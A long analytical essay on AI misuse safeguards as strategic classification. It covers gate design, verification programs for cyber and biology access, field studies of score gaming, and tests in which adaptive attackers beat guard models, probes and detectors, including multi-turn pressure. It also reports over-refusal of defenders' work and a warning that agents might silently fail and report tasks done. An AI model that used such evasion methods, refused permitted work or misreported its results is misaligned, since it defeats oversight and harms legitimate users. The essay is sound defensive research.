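Some patches leave the operator's commitment intact, though. Frankel and Kartik's operator commits to how strongly its response depends on the score. Their model takes the ease of gaming as fixed, but a published bypass makes gaming easier. The operator can reverse this with a patch that makes disguise harder again, without changing that dependence. A patch does damage when it gives more weight to an easily changed feature, such as a turn of phrase, because that feature happens to identify the latest attack. A developer could therefore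 promise to keep its levels of response fixed and to limit the weight of easily changed features, and still be free to improve the estimator in other ways.

An operator can also remove the temptation by not collecting the information that creates it. Braverman and Garg show that noise can substitute for a promise. Suppose the estimator in the two-score example misreads half of the 1s as 2s. A plain yes-or-no gate that helps at 2 then gets 75 percent of its decisions right, and harmful users have no reason to disguise their requests. The operator has no reason to change the gate, because it can't tell which of the 2s are really 1s. Braverman and Garg argue that an institution can more easily commit to a noisier signal than to ignoring relevant information it has. For an AI safeguard, this could mean leaving the most easily changed features out of the estimator. Random noise would be less useful,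 because users could resend a request until the estimator misread it.

Another option is to separate the scoring from the decision. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models an intermediary who combines several features into one score and passes only that score to the decision-maker. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that the score is right on average. The decision-maker can then make the best use of the score without having to resist overusing the features behind it. An AI company could give these jobs to two teams, but an outside scorer would be more credible because the company's executives could overrule an internal one. Neither arrangement fully solves the problem of reported bypasses, because the decision-maker learns something from a report that the score was supposed to hide.

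Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage, so a competitive market tends toward the fixed point. The same could happen among AI developers if users learn disguises that work on many companies' safeguards. A developer that kept its gate flat would then bear the full disadvantage of using its score less, while its competitors shared the benefit of less gaming. In that case, an industry agreement or a regulation could get developers to keep their gates flat when none would do so alone.

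*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that an operator leads the game only if it updates more slowly than users adapt. If it retrains much faster, it becomes the follower, because users start to choose their behavior based on how it will react. Some ride-sharing drivers have done this by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

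Zrnic and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, a common type of classifier, both the operator and the users can do better when the users lead and the operator follows. But this requires the operator to adapt much faster than the users, and an AI developer often can't. People can copy a published bypass within hours, while a new classifier may take weeks to train and test.

A fixed schedule of updates would help a developer act as leader, since the developer couldn't respond to every report by sharpening the gate. The schedule would also leave known bypasses open between updates, which may be acceptable for routine software flaws but not for biological weapons. The developer would need an exception for emergencies, defined before the next report arrives, because almost any bypass can look like an emergency once it has been reported.

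## What does the gate cost honest users, and does verification help?

Under a strict gate, honest users have requests refused and spend time rewording them, and the burden is greater for people who find rewording hard. Verification, in which the operator checks who a user is before loosening the gate, can remove most of this burden for established professionals but helps people without institutional backing much less. Verified accounts still need a gate because impostors can steal or rent them.

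### Two measures of the burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the **social burden** of a classifier. For an AI safeguard, it is

social burden = the average, over harmless users, of the least effort that would get their request through

Braverman and Garg's cost of strategy counts only the effort that harmless users actually make. The two measures agree when everyone who falls short of the threshold finds it worthwhile to reach it. At a threshold of 52 on the 1-to-100 scale, with a disguise cost of 1/3 per point, both total 1.

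The measures give different results once honest users stop trying to pass. When full help was worth 10 to harmful users and 1 to harmless ones, the operator needed a threshold of 79. The 29 harmless users from 50 to 78 would together need 145 units of effort to pass. Only the two closest to the threshold make the effort, and they use 1 unit in total. The cost of strategy is therefore the same as at a threshold of 52, although the gate now refuses 27 harmless users. Braverman and Garg count those refusals separately, as lost accuracy.

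Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it doesn't depend on how people respond to the gate. That suits AI safeguards, since many honest users don't know how to respond. Braverman and Garg object that a high social burden may reflect poor features more than gaming. If the estimator wrongly gives a harmless request a score of 40, its sender faces a burden of 10/3 even under the plain threshold of 50. The operator should care about the cause, because a smaller safety margin wouldn't fix a bad estimate.

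Milli and colleagues also prove that, once users adapt, any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one imposes a higher social burden. On the 1-to-100 scale, raising the threshold from 50 to 51 and then to 52 makes the gate more accurate each time, but the total burden rises from 0 to 1/3 and then to 1. They suggest choosing a threshold in between, or starting at the ordinary one and raising it slowly as people learn to game it. Anthropic did the opposite for biology. It launched Fable 5 with a very wide margin and narrowed it later. Starting strict makes sense where the first successful misuse could be a disaster.

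### When disguise is harder for some people

A programmer who writes in a second language may need much longer than a colleague to find wording that passes. If one group needs κ times as much effort as another and the two are otherwise identical, Milli and colleagues show that

gap in social burden = (κ − 1) × the burden on the first group

With κ = 2, tightening the gate by one point, from a threshold of 51 to 52, triples the total gap from 1/3 to 1.

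A gap in burden can also appear when disguise is equally hard for everyone. In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In their simulations, raising the lending threshold to guard against gaming always widened the gap in burden. Security professionals are in a similar position because their honest requests start out looking riskier than other people's.

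Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study who suffers from the gate's mistakes. Suppose disguise takes effort of 1/3 per point for group A and 2/3 for group B, and the operator has to use one threshold for both. A threshold of 52 is perfect for group A but refuses the harmless user at 50 in group B, who would need effort of 4/3. A threshold of 51 is perfect for group B but admits the harmful user at 49 in group A. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, any sensible threshold wrongly admits only people who find disguise easy and wrongly refuses only people who find it hard.

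Subsidizing the second group's disguise costs can leave everyone except the operator worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1 and the best single threshold is about 0.40. At that threshold, the operator classifies everyone in group B correctly but accepts some unqualified members of group A. The operator then pays 44 percent of group B's costs. This brings the groups closer together, so a stricter threshold of about 0.55 now produces fewer errors overall, and the operator adopts it. It then rejects the unqualified members of group A, but also some qualified members of group B. Those who still get in need more effort than before, even with the subsidy. A group B applicant who starts at 0.35 needs effort worth 0.99 instead of 0.47.

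Hu and colleagues note that an operator can avoid this by keeping its threshold fixed when it offers the subsidy. It can also subsidize real improvement instead of disguise. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of improvement but not of manipulation. A large enough subsidy of this kind narrows the gap between groups in how many people improve.

Braverman and Garg suggest a less obvious remedy, making the score noisier. In their example, two groups have the same qualifications, but disguise is harder for one than the other, and the operator uses one threshold for both. The smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether disguise is harder or easier for it, because the best overall threshold is closer to the majority's best threshold. With enough noise in the score, a small improvement raises the chance of acceptance only slightly. Nobody in either group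 then has a reason to game, so it no longer matters that disguise is harder for one group, and both get equally accurate decisions.

Noise can even raise overall accuracy. One example has two groups of equal size, one of which needs ten times as much effort per point of disguise. By Braverman and Garg's formulas, the noisy score keeps about 91 percent of the accuracy that screening would add if nobody gamed the score, and the exact score keeps about 88 percent. The gain is small and depends on users being unable to resend a request.

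Braverman and Garg also observe that a group with its own gate benefits when disguise is hard, because the operator can judge that group more accurately. Verification makes separate gates possible.

### How refusals affect people who use AI

Partial help seems to annoy people much less than refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot exchanges, for a total of 3,840. Participants imagined a harmless or malicious motive for each request. A question about classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for offensive material. They then read one of five kinds of prewritten reply and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

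Participants rated complete answers highest. "Partial compliance", which gave general information without usable details, came second, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. Refusals with an explanation and redirections to a safer topic ranked between partial compliance and bare refusals. Participants gave almost the same ratings whether they were playing an honest or a malicious user.

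This is weaker support for graded gates than it looks. Participants had no task to finish, so they never found out whether the missing details mattered. The partial replies were also deliberately vague and didn't mention any omissions, so some of their appeal may come from hiding the refusal. The redirections, which openly declined and then offered related information, were closer to an honest partial answer, and participants liked them less.

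Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom chose partial compliance. Six reward models, which grade answers during training, often ranked it lowest among the refusals. The language models predate GPT-5 and its safe-completion training.

The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study had tasks to finish while under attack. Models refused 34.3 percent of their prompts about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about vulnerability assessment and 18.9 percent about responding to an incident. Across all tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. Models refused half of the prompts that combined an alarming technical word with a claim of authorization, compared with 28.7 percent of those with the alarming word alone.

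Honest users may not be able to prevent refusals just by avoiding certain words. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained alarming words or a claim of authorization ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One given a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning did so 83 percent of the time. Defensive work resembles attack in substance as well as vocabulary, so honest users may have to change what they ask.

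A person can at least try again, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated security agent might fail silently and report the job as done. They didn't test agents.

Users of newer systems report similar problems. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton (2026) describes a block in April 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.7. Helton had asked for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for tracking code changes. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for Cursor, a coding tool, a developer of security software writes that Opus 4.8 blocked most prompts. These anecdotes can't establish how often such blocks occur, and both concern Opus models. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards probably interrupt more work, since Anthropic calls them "intentionally broad" and uses Opus 4.8 as their fallback.

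Developers encourage rewording. Anthropic's help page for Fable suggests editing a blocked message and retrying. The sample block notice in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) tells users who think the flag is wrong to try rephrasing. Honest users therefore rewrite flagged requests too, and an operator that treated every rewrite as suspicious would punish people for following its advice. Like Hu and colleagues' subsidy, the advice makes disguise easier for everyone, and if the operator tightens the gate in response, honest users who don't reword end up worse off.

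### Verification as a second signal

Typing a claim of authorization takes no effort for either the programmer or the intruder. Campbell (2026) argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that authorization should reach the model as a signal from the system instead of as text in the prompt. Such a signal is informative if it is much easier for honest professionals to get than for impostors. A security firm already has a business registration, certified staff and old test reports. The intruder would have to forge these, or steal or rent an account from someone who has them.

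In the example with a threshold of 79, suppose a harmful user must pay 4 to rent a verified account for one answer. He then has at most 6 left to gain, so he will raise his score by at most 17 points, and a threshold of 67 keeps him out. The operator can lower the threshold for verified accounts by three points for each unit the rental costs. If the rental costs nearly 10, the threshold can return to 50, and verified honest users don't need to reword anything.

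Verification helps less when a misuser can reuse a rented account. If he gets ten answers from one account, it costs him only 0.4 per answer, and the threshold can come down by only one point. How much verification helps therefore depends on how quickly the operator notices misuse and closes the account.

Honest users also gain from reusing a verification. If applying takes as much effort as five answers are worth, it is a minor burden for a professional who sends hundreds of requests, but it isn't worthwhile for someone who sends two.

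### What the programs check and unlock

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The table shows its levels as of May 2026, for models that OpenAI has since superseded. It also shows the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming means imitating a real attacker to test defenses.

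| Level | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Identity and defensive purpose | Finding and ranking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Stronger verification, approved uses, account controls | Authorized red teaming and penetration testing |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organizations, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
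| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Also proof of offensive security work, such as accreditation or certified testers, and background checks | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |

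In OpenAI's example of the difference, someone asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The default model either blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live outside system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable, so the extra verification mostly lets users make requests that the other models would refuse.

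Some requests are prohibited at every access level. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems for users with Trusted Access. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in all three tiers, along with any request that states malicious intent. The program applies to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology safeguards as before.

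Anthropic and OpenAI have separate programs for biology. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which Anthropic can adjust safeguards for eligible applicants. In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organization, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The last check is useful because an impostor with a stolen identity would also need a plausible project for that institution.

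### Stolen and rented accounts

Both companies protect verified accounts against theft. For its most permissive models, OpenAI requires phishing-resistant login methods, which a fake website can't capture. Anthropic requires the same for its upper two tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. API keys, the codes that programs use to reach a model, are easy to copy. Anthropic already makes Defense Access customers replace them every seven days and will stop accepting them after December 15.

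None of this stops a legitimate customer from renting out access, because the customer can pass every login check. Limits on users help more. Anthropic allows up to 75 people with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access, all from the team named in the application. Customers need separate approval to use the program for clients, and in an approved managed service the clients never prompt the model themselves. Defense Access has no default user limit for organizations, and on Team plans it covers every user, so it is probably the easiest tier to share.

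Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. An impostor can therefore learn from rejections, but far more slowly than in a chat window, and each attempt leaves identifying details behind.

### People without institutions

An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic with a photo ID and a paid plan, but only for Defense Access. That tier covers confirming a vulnerability, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which only organizations can get. A small testing firm without accreditation needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. A skilled freelancer may meet none of these requirements while posing no more risk than an employee of a firm that meets them all.

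Some organizations can't qualify for access just by improving their paperwork. Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an organization operates, and whether someone could divert the organization's access or force it to hand that access over. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These security concerns are sensible, but they may exclude an honest researcher because of the country they work in, however much effort they make.

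Access can also depend on the tool a person uses. The developer in the Cursor thread applied for verification, and Anthropic replied that the request had to go through Cursor. Cursor had no way to submit one. Anthropic now accepts applications for the lower two tiers through third-party platforms that support the program.

Verification also takes too long to help a defender who is first refused during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions.

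### What verification costs in privacy

Applicants give Anthropic a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. The program also requires Anthropic to keep customers' data, and by default, people may review exchanges that automated checks flag. This retention and review is a serious drawback for a defender whose prompts contain a client's unpatched flaws.

Large organizations have more options than individuals. Those already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption in the program for internal use, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data on cloud systems they control. An individual who wants verified access will usually have to accept the monitoring. Monitoring also makes it risky to misuse a rented account, so an operator can't simply drop it to protect privacy.

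### Verification, a graded gate or both?

Much depends on how many honest users can verify. In the example with a threshold of 79, suppose that verification costs honest users 0.1 per request, keeps out every impostor and gives full help from a score of 50. Everyone else faces either the plain threshold or the straight ramp that gradually increases help from 50 to 79. If 60 percent of honest users at each score can verify, honest users lose the equivalent of this many full answers:

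| Gate for unverified users | Nobody can verify | 60 percent can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal below 79 | 28 | 12.9 |
| Straight ramp | 14.5 | 7.5 |

Refusing all unverified users beats the ramp alone only if more than about 54 percent of honest users can verify. Combining verification with the ramp is best in this example, because the ramp helps honest users who can't verify.

Verification can replace a graded gate where partial answers are useless to honest users or dangerous if misused, and where nearly all legitimate users belong to organizations that can prove what they do. Exploit development for professional red teams comes close to meeting these conditions, because a partial exploit is of little use to a tester and the firms have records of their work. Where students, volunteers and occasional users make up much of the honest demand, as in everyday security work, verification works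 better alongside partial help. OpenAI's default response to the request for a demonstration can combine the two by offering safer help and linking to the verification program in the block notice.

For biological weapons, verification alone is not enough, because one stolen or misused account could cause irreparable damage. The operator still needs to firmly refuse requests at the top of the risk scale, even from verified users.

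Adding verification can also hurt people who remain unverified. Suppose 10 of every 100 flagged requests are harmful, and 80 of the 90 harmless ones then move to verified accounts. Half of the remaining flagged requests are now harmful, so retraining will favor a stricter gate for the honest users who remain. Hu and colleagues' advice on subsidies applies here as well, so the operator should leave the ordinary gate unchanged when it opens the verified route.

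## What has been measured when people adapt to a score?

Field studies confirm that people tamper with a score once something valuable depends on it. In the most direct test, an experiment in Kenya, payment rules designed to account for this made smaller errors than ordinary rules. In one set of tests on a language model, most of the safeguards barely slowed an attacker who could adapt to them. None of these studies compares a graded response with a binary one, so they don't test the main claim for graded gates.

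### Phone records in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, which gives applicants a reason to change their phone use. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites the case of a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

To study gaming under controlled conditions, the researchers built an app that imitates these lenders, and 1,557 adults in Nairobi installed it. The app recorded phone use, such as when people called or texted. In the control weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. The researchers then rewarded one behavior at a time, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, the app paid up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose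 phone use made them look like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner.

By rewarding single behaviors, the researchers measured how hard it is for people to disguise what they do, which operators of AI safeguards mostly have to guess. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a behavior as someone at the 10th.

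The final stage compared two kinds of payment rule, each based on at most three behaviors. The ordinary rule used the behaviors that best predicted the trait in the control weeks, while the manipulation-aware rule used those the researchers expected to predict it best once people had responded to the rule.

High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. At the estimated disguise cost, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response. The manipulation-aware rule deducted about 0.1 cents per text, so a typical participant would send about three fewer. It moved some of the weight to evening texts, which are harder to change, and paid slightly less for outgoing calls. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a flatter response is likewise better where gaming is easy.

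The researchers assigned the rules at random and showed the formula to some participants but not others. The table gives the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on each person's true trait. This figure is an average over all the traits that gives large differences extra weight.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
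| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed, the researchers' forecast | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Formula disclosed, measured | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11 percent lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The manipulation-aware rule does slightly worse when nobody games it, so an operator who compared the two rules on old records would pick the wrong one.

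Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. If the operator switched to the manipulation-aware rule at the same time, the increase was only 9.3 percent. Secrecy reduced effective gaming. Among participants who knew only which trait the app was meant to detect, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw the formula. But each challenge lasted less than a week and paid out only at the end, so the experiment measured the effect of secrecy before users had many results to learn from.

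The model predicted that disclosure would double the ordinary rule's error, but the error rose by less than a quarter, probably because people exploited the easiest behaviors less fully than the model assumed. This suggests that a safety margin that assumes people game the score perfectly will be wider than most users require. The result is less reassuring for dangerous requests, where the operator has to worry about the rare person with 30 SIM cards and several free months.

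An operator may be able to estimate roughly what disguise costs without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30. Even so, in simulations for income in their 2026 online appendix, a rule built on these predictions achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs made possible. For the other trait they tried, performance on a reasoning test, the predictions made no real difference. Estimates from a developer's own testers might be similarly useful, if only as a starting point.

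In a simulation of repeated retraining, an ordinary rule came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but then got worse again. For the reasoning test, it eventually did worse than before any retraining.

The experiment is limited evidence about AI safeguards. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so a rule made large errors even when nobody gamed it. Participants earned about $3 to $4 a week on average under the disclosed rules, and unlike some AI users, none of them needed an answer for their work or wanted to harm anyone. Most importantly, the payment under both rules rose in a straight line with the predicted trait, between a floor of 50 shillings and a cap of 1,000. The experiment therefore supports designing a slope with gaming in mind, but it can't show whether a slope works better than a cutoff.

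### A known cutoff in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families at or below the cutoff of 47 qualified for subsidized health insurance, and later for other programs. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people.

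The central government gave local officials the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people dropped abruptly just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the following years. National household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, showed no such break in 1993, 1997 or 2003. Camacho and Conover found that neither the formula itself, the economy nor the choice of neighborhoods caused the break. By their rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. The misdirected benefits would come to about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

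Much of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than families, manipulated the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with nearly the same answers and a score of 31. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes.

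The score of 31 was lower than necessary, since 47 would have been enough, whereas users in models of strategic classification go no further than they need to. An official who invents one set of answers and copies it thousands of times does about the same work for either score. A benefit that grew gradually as scores fell would not have deterred this copying, and might have led officials to invent even lower scores. A gradual gate for an AI system has the same weakness against ready-made disguises.

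Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later work that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census.

Families can also game a cutoff without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) studied a national welfare program in the country of Georgia and found many households clustered on the favorable side of a benefit cutoff. Neither this study nor the Colombian one includes a sloped benefit, so they show only that people game cutoffs. Comparing Colombia's results with Kenya's wouldn't fill that gap, because the stakes, the people gaming the system and their methods all differed.

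Researchers often estimate a program's effect by comparing people just above and just below its cutoff, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. In their study of the Colombian data, Camacho and Conover point out that this assumption fails once someone has moved people across the cutoff. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it judged a threshold by comparing requests that barely passed with requests that barely failed, because some of those that passed would be harmful requests that users had disguised just enough.

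### Attackers who know the safeguard

Tests on language models have an advantage over field studies because researchers can run a new attack on each safeguard and see how well it holds up. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. For each safeguard, they used an automated attack that targeted that safeguard specifically and searched for prompts that would get past it.

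| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| A separate guard model that checks prompts and answers | 3% |
| A vote over several slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65% |
| Each of the other five | Not clearly different from no safeguard |

The other five included a filter for unlikely text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and two probes of the kind that Anthropic's cascade uses. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt from an ordinary test set, one probe scored the harmful one as riskier 93 percent of the time. But in a measured case of Goodhart's law, it blocked none of the attacker's prompts, because the attacker had moved those prompts' scores into the range the probe gave to harmless ones.

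Anthropic's cascade held up well against human attackers, so the result doesn't mean that every probe is useless. But the cascade protects a much newer model, and its probe doesn't make the final decision alone.

Even the guard model's success depended on the attacker. A second automated attacker, which rewrote its own prompts, beat the guard model 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth of the first attacker's search budget. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had run only the first attack, the guard model would have looked about six times as strong as it did against the second.

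Operators often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of harmful prompts. The share that gets past both is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10 percent and they fail independently, only 1 percent gets past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent does. The formula assumes that both safeguards see the same prompt, while a real attacker will look for new prompts that beat the combination.

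When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together, more attacks succeeded than expected from testing each safeguard separately, in every comparison precise enough to judge. The full system also refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 percent expected from the separate tests. The researchers had set each adjustable threshold to block only 1 percent of ordinary instructions, so a threshold that seems lenient on one set of harmless requests can be severe on another. A graded gate with several checks would therefore also need testing as a complete system.

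### An attacker who sees the score

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector against an attacker who can see its risk score. The detector protects diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of an answer at once instead of writing it word by word. One classifier scores the prompt, and another scores the model's internal state before it produces any of the answer. The detector combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result passes a threshold.

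The detector did well against nine sets of harmful prompts that didn't adapt to it. On the model LLaDA-8B, it cut their average success rate from 63.3 to 3.3 percent. An automated attacker then received the combined score after each attempt, which showed whether a rewritten prompt looked safer to the detector. After nine rounds, it had succeeded on 11.11 percent of its harmful goals. The same kind of attack succeeded 0.56 percent of the time when it didn't adapt to the detector.

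Those two figures aren't directly comparable because the higher one counts a goal as reached if any attempt worked, so some of the increase comes from having more tries. To isolate the value of the score, a test would need a second attacker with the same number of tries who saw only refusals. The success rate was still rising with the number of rounds, and the attacker couldn't inspect the classifiers directly, so 11 percent is not an upper limit.

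The experiment is a rough guide to the danger of showing users a numerical score. We can infer little from it about how much users could learn from the quality of a graded gate's answers, which is a much noisier signal.

Hazimeh and colleagues' main results also show why a comparison of detectors has to account for how often each one refuses harmless prompts. On LLaDA-8B, the combined detector let through 3.3 percent of attacks, compared with 11.3 percent for the prompt classifier alone. But it also refused 15.6 percent of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 12.2 percent for the classifier. Part of its advantage may therefore come from being stricter. To rule this out, researchers would have to adjust the two thresholds until both detectors refused the same share of harmless prompts, and then compare how many attacks each let through.

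### Pressure over several turns

Many users who get a refusal push back instead of starting again. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) turned 466 risky medical questions into four-turn conversations. In one condition, the follow-up messages came from a fixed script. In another, an AI attacker read the conversation and decided how to press further. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers at each turn.

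| Model and attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive attacker | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adaptive attacker | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have looked about equally safe in a single-turn test, but under continued pressure GPT-4.1-mini gave in while Claude became more cautious. Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9 percent of its first replies and 38.8 percent of its fourth replies. It seems to have treated persistence as a sign of risk, much as a safeguard that scores whole conversations would. Both models date from 2025, and another AI model judged the answers, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that the two models moved in opposite directions.

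Letting the attacker choose its approach made the largest difference. When the attacker could adapt only the wording of a fixed sequence of tactics, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate at turn 4 was 59.7 percent, almost the same as with the unchanged script. Researchers who test a gate by rewording old attacks may therefore miss most of what an adaptive attacker can do.

In one conversation, GPT-4.1-mini first refused a dangerous request, then offered general information on a related subject, and finally gave specific unsafe instructions. This illustrates the worry that partial help gives an attacker something to build on, but it is a single example, and the study didn't test whether a firm refusal at the second turn would have prevented the unsafe instructions.

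Sheoran and Hao also tested a response milder than refusal. A classifier checked each message, and if it detected a risk, the system gave the model a warning with the kind of risk and the expected behavior, but left the answer to the model. This cut the share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers that were unsafe at turn 4 from 78.8 to 26.6 percent, although 46.1 percent were still unsafe at turn 2 with the warnings.

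The classifier also raised false alarms on 45 of 100 harmless prompts. The prompts came from a collection that tests for excessive caution, so the rate for ordinary patients could be much lower. A false alarm here does less damage than a refusal would, since the model can still answer. But the study didn't test the same classifier with refusals, so it can't show whether the warning was a better choice.

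The classifier put 95.5 percent of messages in the correct category at turn 1, but 48.5 percent at turn 4. It still flagged nearly all of them as risky, missing between 1 and 7 percent, but often put them in the wrong risk category. A simple warning could still work, because the model received one even when the category was wrong. A system that chooses its response by subject would be more vulnerable. If a conversation about a severe risk drifted into a category with a lenient response, the attacker could get more help even though the conversation looked no safer overall.

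### What a direct comparison would need

A direct comparison of a threshold gate and a gradual one would use the same model and risk estimator for both, and let users adapt to each separately. Ideally, it would have three groups. The first would be refused above a threshold, the second would get a weaker model above a threshold, and the third would get answers that lost detail gradually as the risk score rose. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from reducing detail gradually or just from offering something better than a refusal.

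Harmless users should bear the same burden in all three groups, measured by how much useful help they lose. Counting only refusals would miss the help lost through partial answers. Suppose the binary gate refuses 50 of every 1,000 harmless requests, while the graded gate refuses 20 and gives partial answers to 60. If a partial answer is worth half a full one to these users, they lose the equivalent of 50 full answers under either gate. If it is worth three quarters, they lose only 35 under the graded gate, and the operator could make that gate stricter before comparing the two. To estimate what partial answers are worth, the researchers would have to give honest participants real tasks and check what they finished. The time users spend rewording requests should also count toward the burden.

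Honest users adapt too, so two gates that burden them equally at the start may not do so a month later. The researchers could solve this by running each gate at several levels of strictness and plotting the harm that gets through against the help that honest users lose. They could then compare the gates at points where honest users lose the same amount of help.

The attackers need harmless tasks that require the same skills as harmful ones, such as finding flaws researchers have planted in test software. Each attacker should face only one gate, because what they learn from one could carry over to another. Their pay should depend on what they achieve with the answers, not on whether they get past the gate. Otherwise they would have no reason to care if a disguise made an answer useless. Some attackers should earn money for every partial result and others only for a complete one. Comparing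 the two groups would test the theory that a graded gate works worst against people who get most of what they want from a small part of an answer.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, also explains that people may find easier ways to game a rule over time. To imitate this, the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective methods and discussed ways of changing each behavior with participants when they joined. A test of AI safeguards could start with attackers working alone, then let those facing the same gate share what they have learned. If the graded gate did better only in the first phase, its advantage probably wouldn't last in public use.

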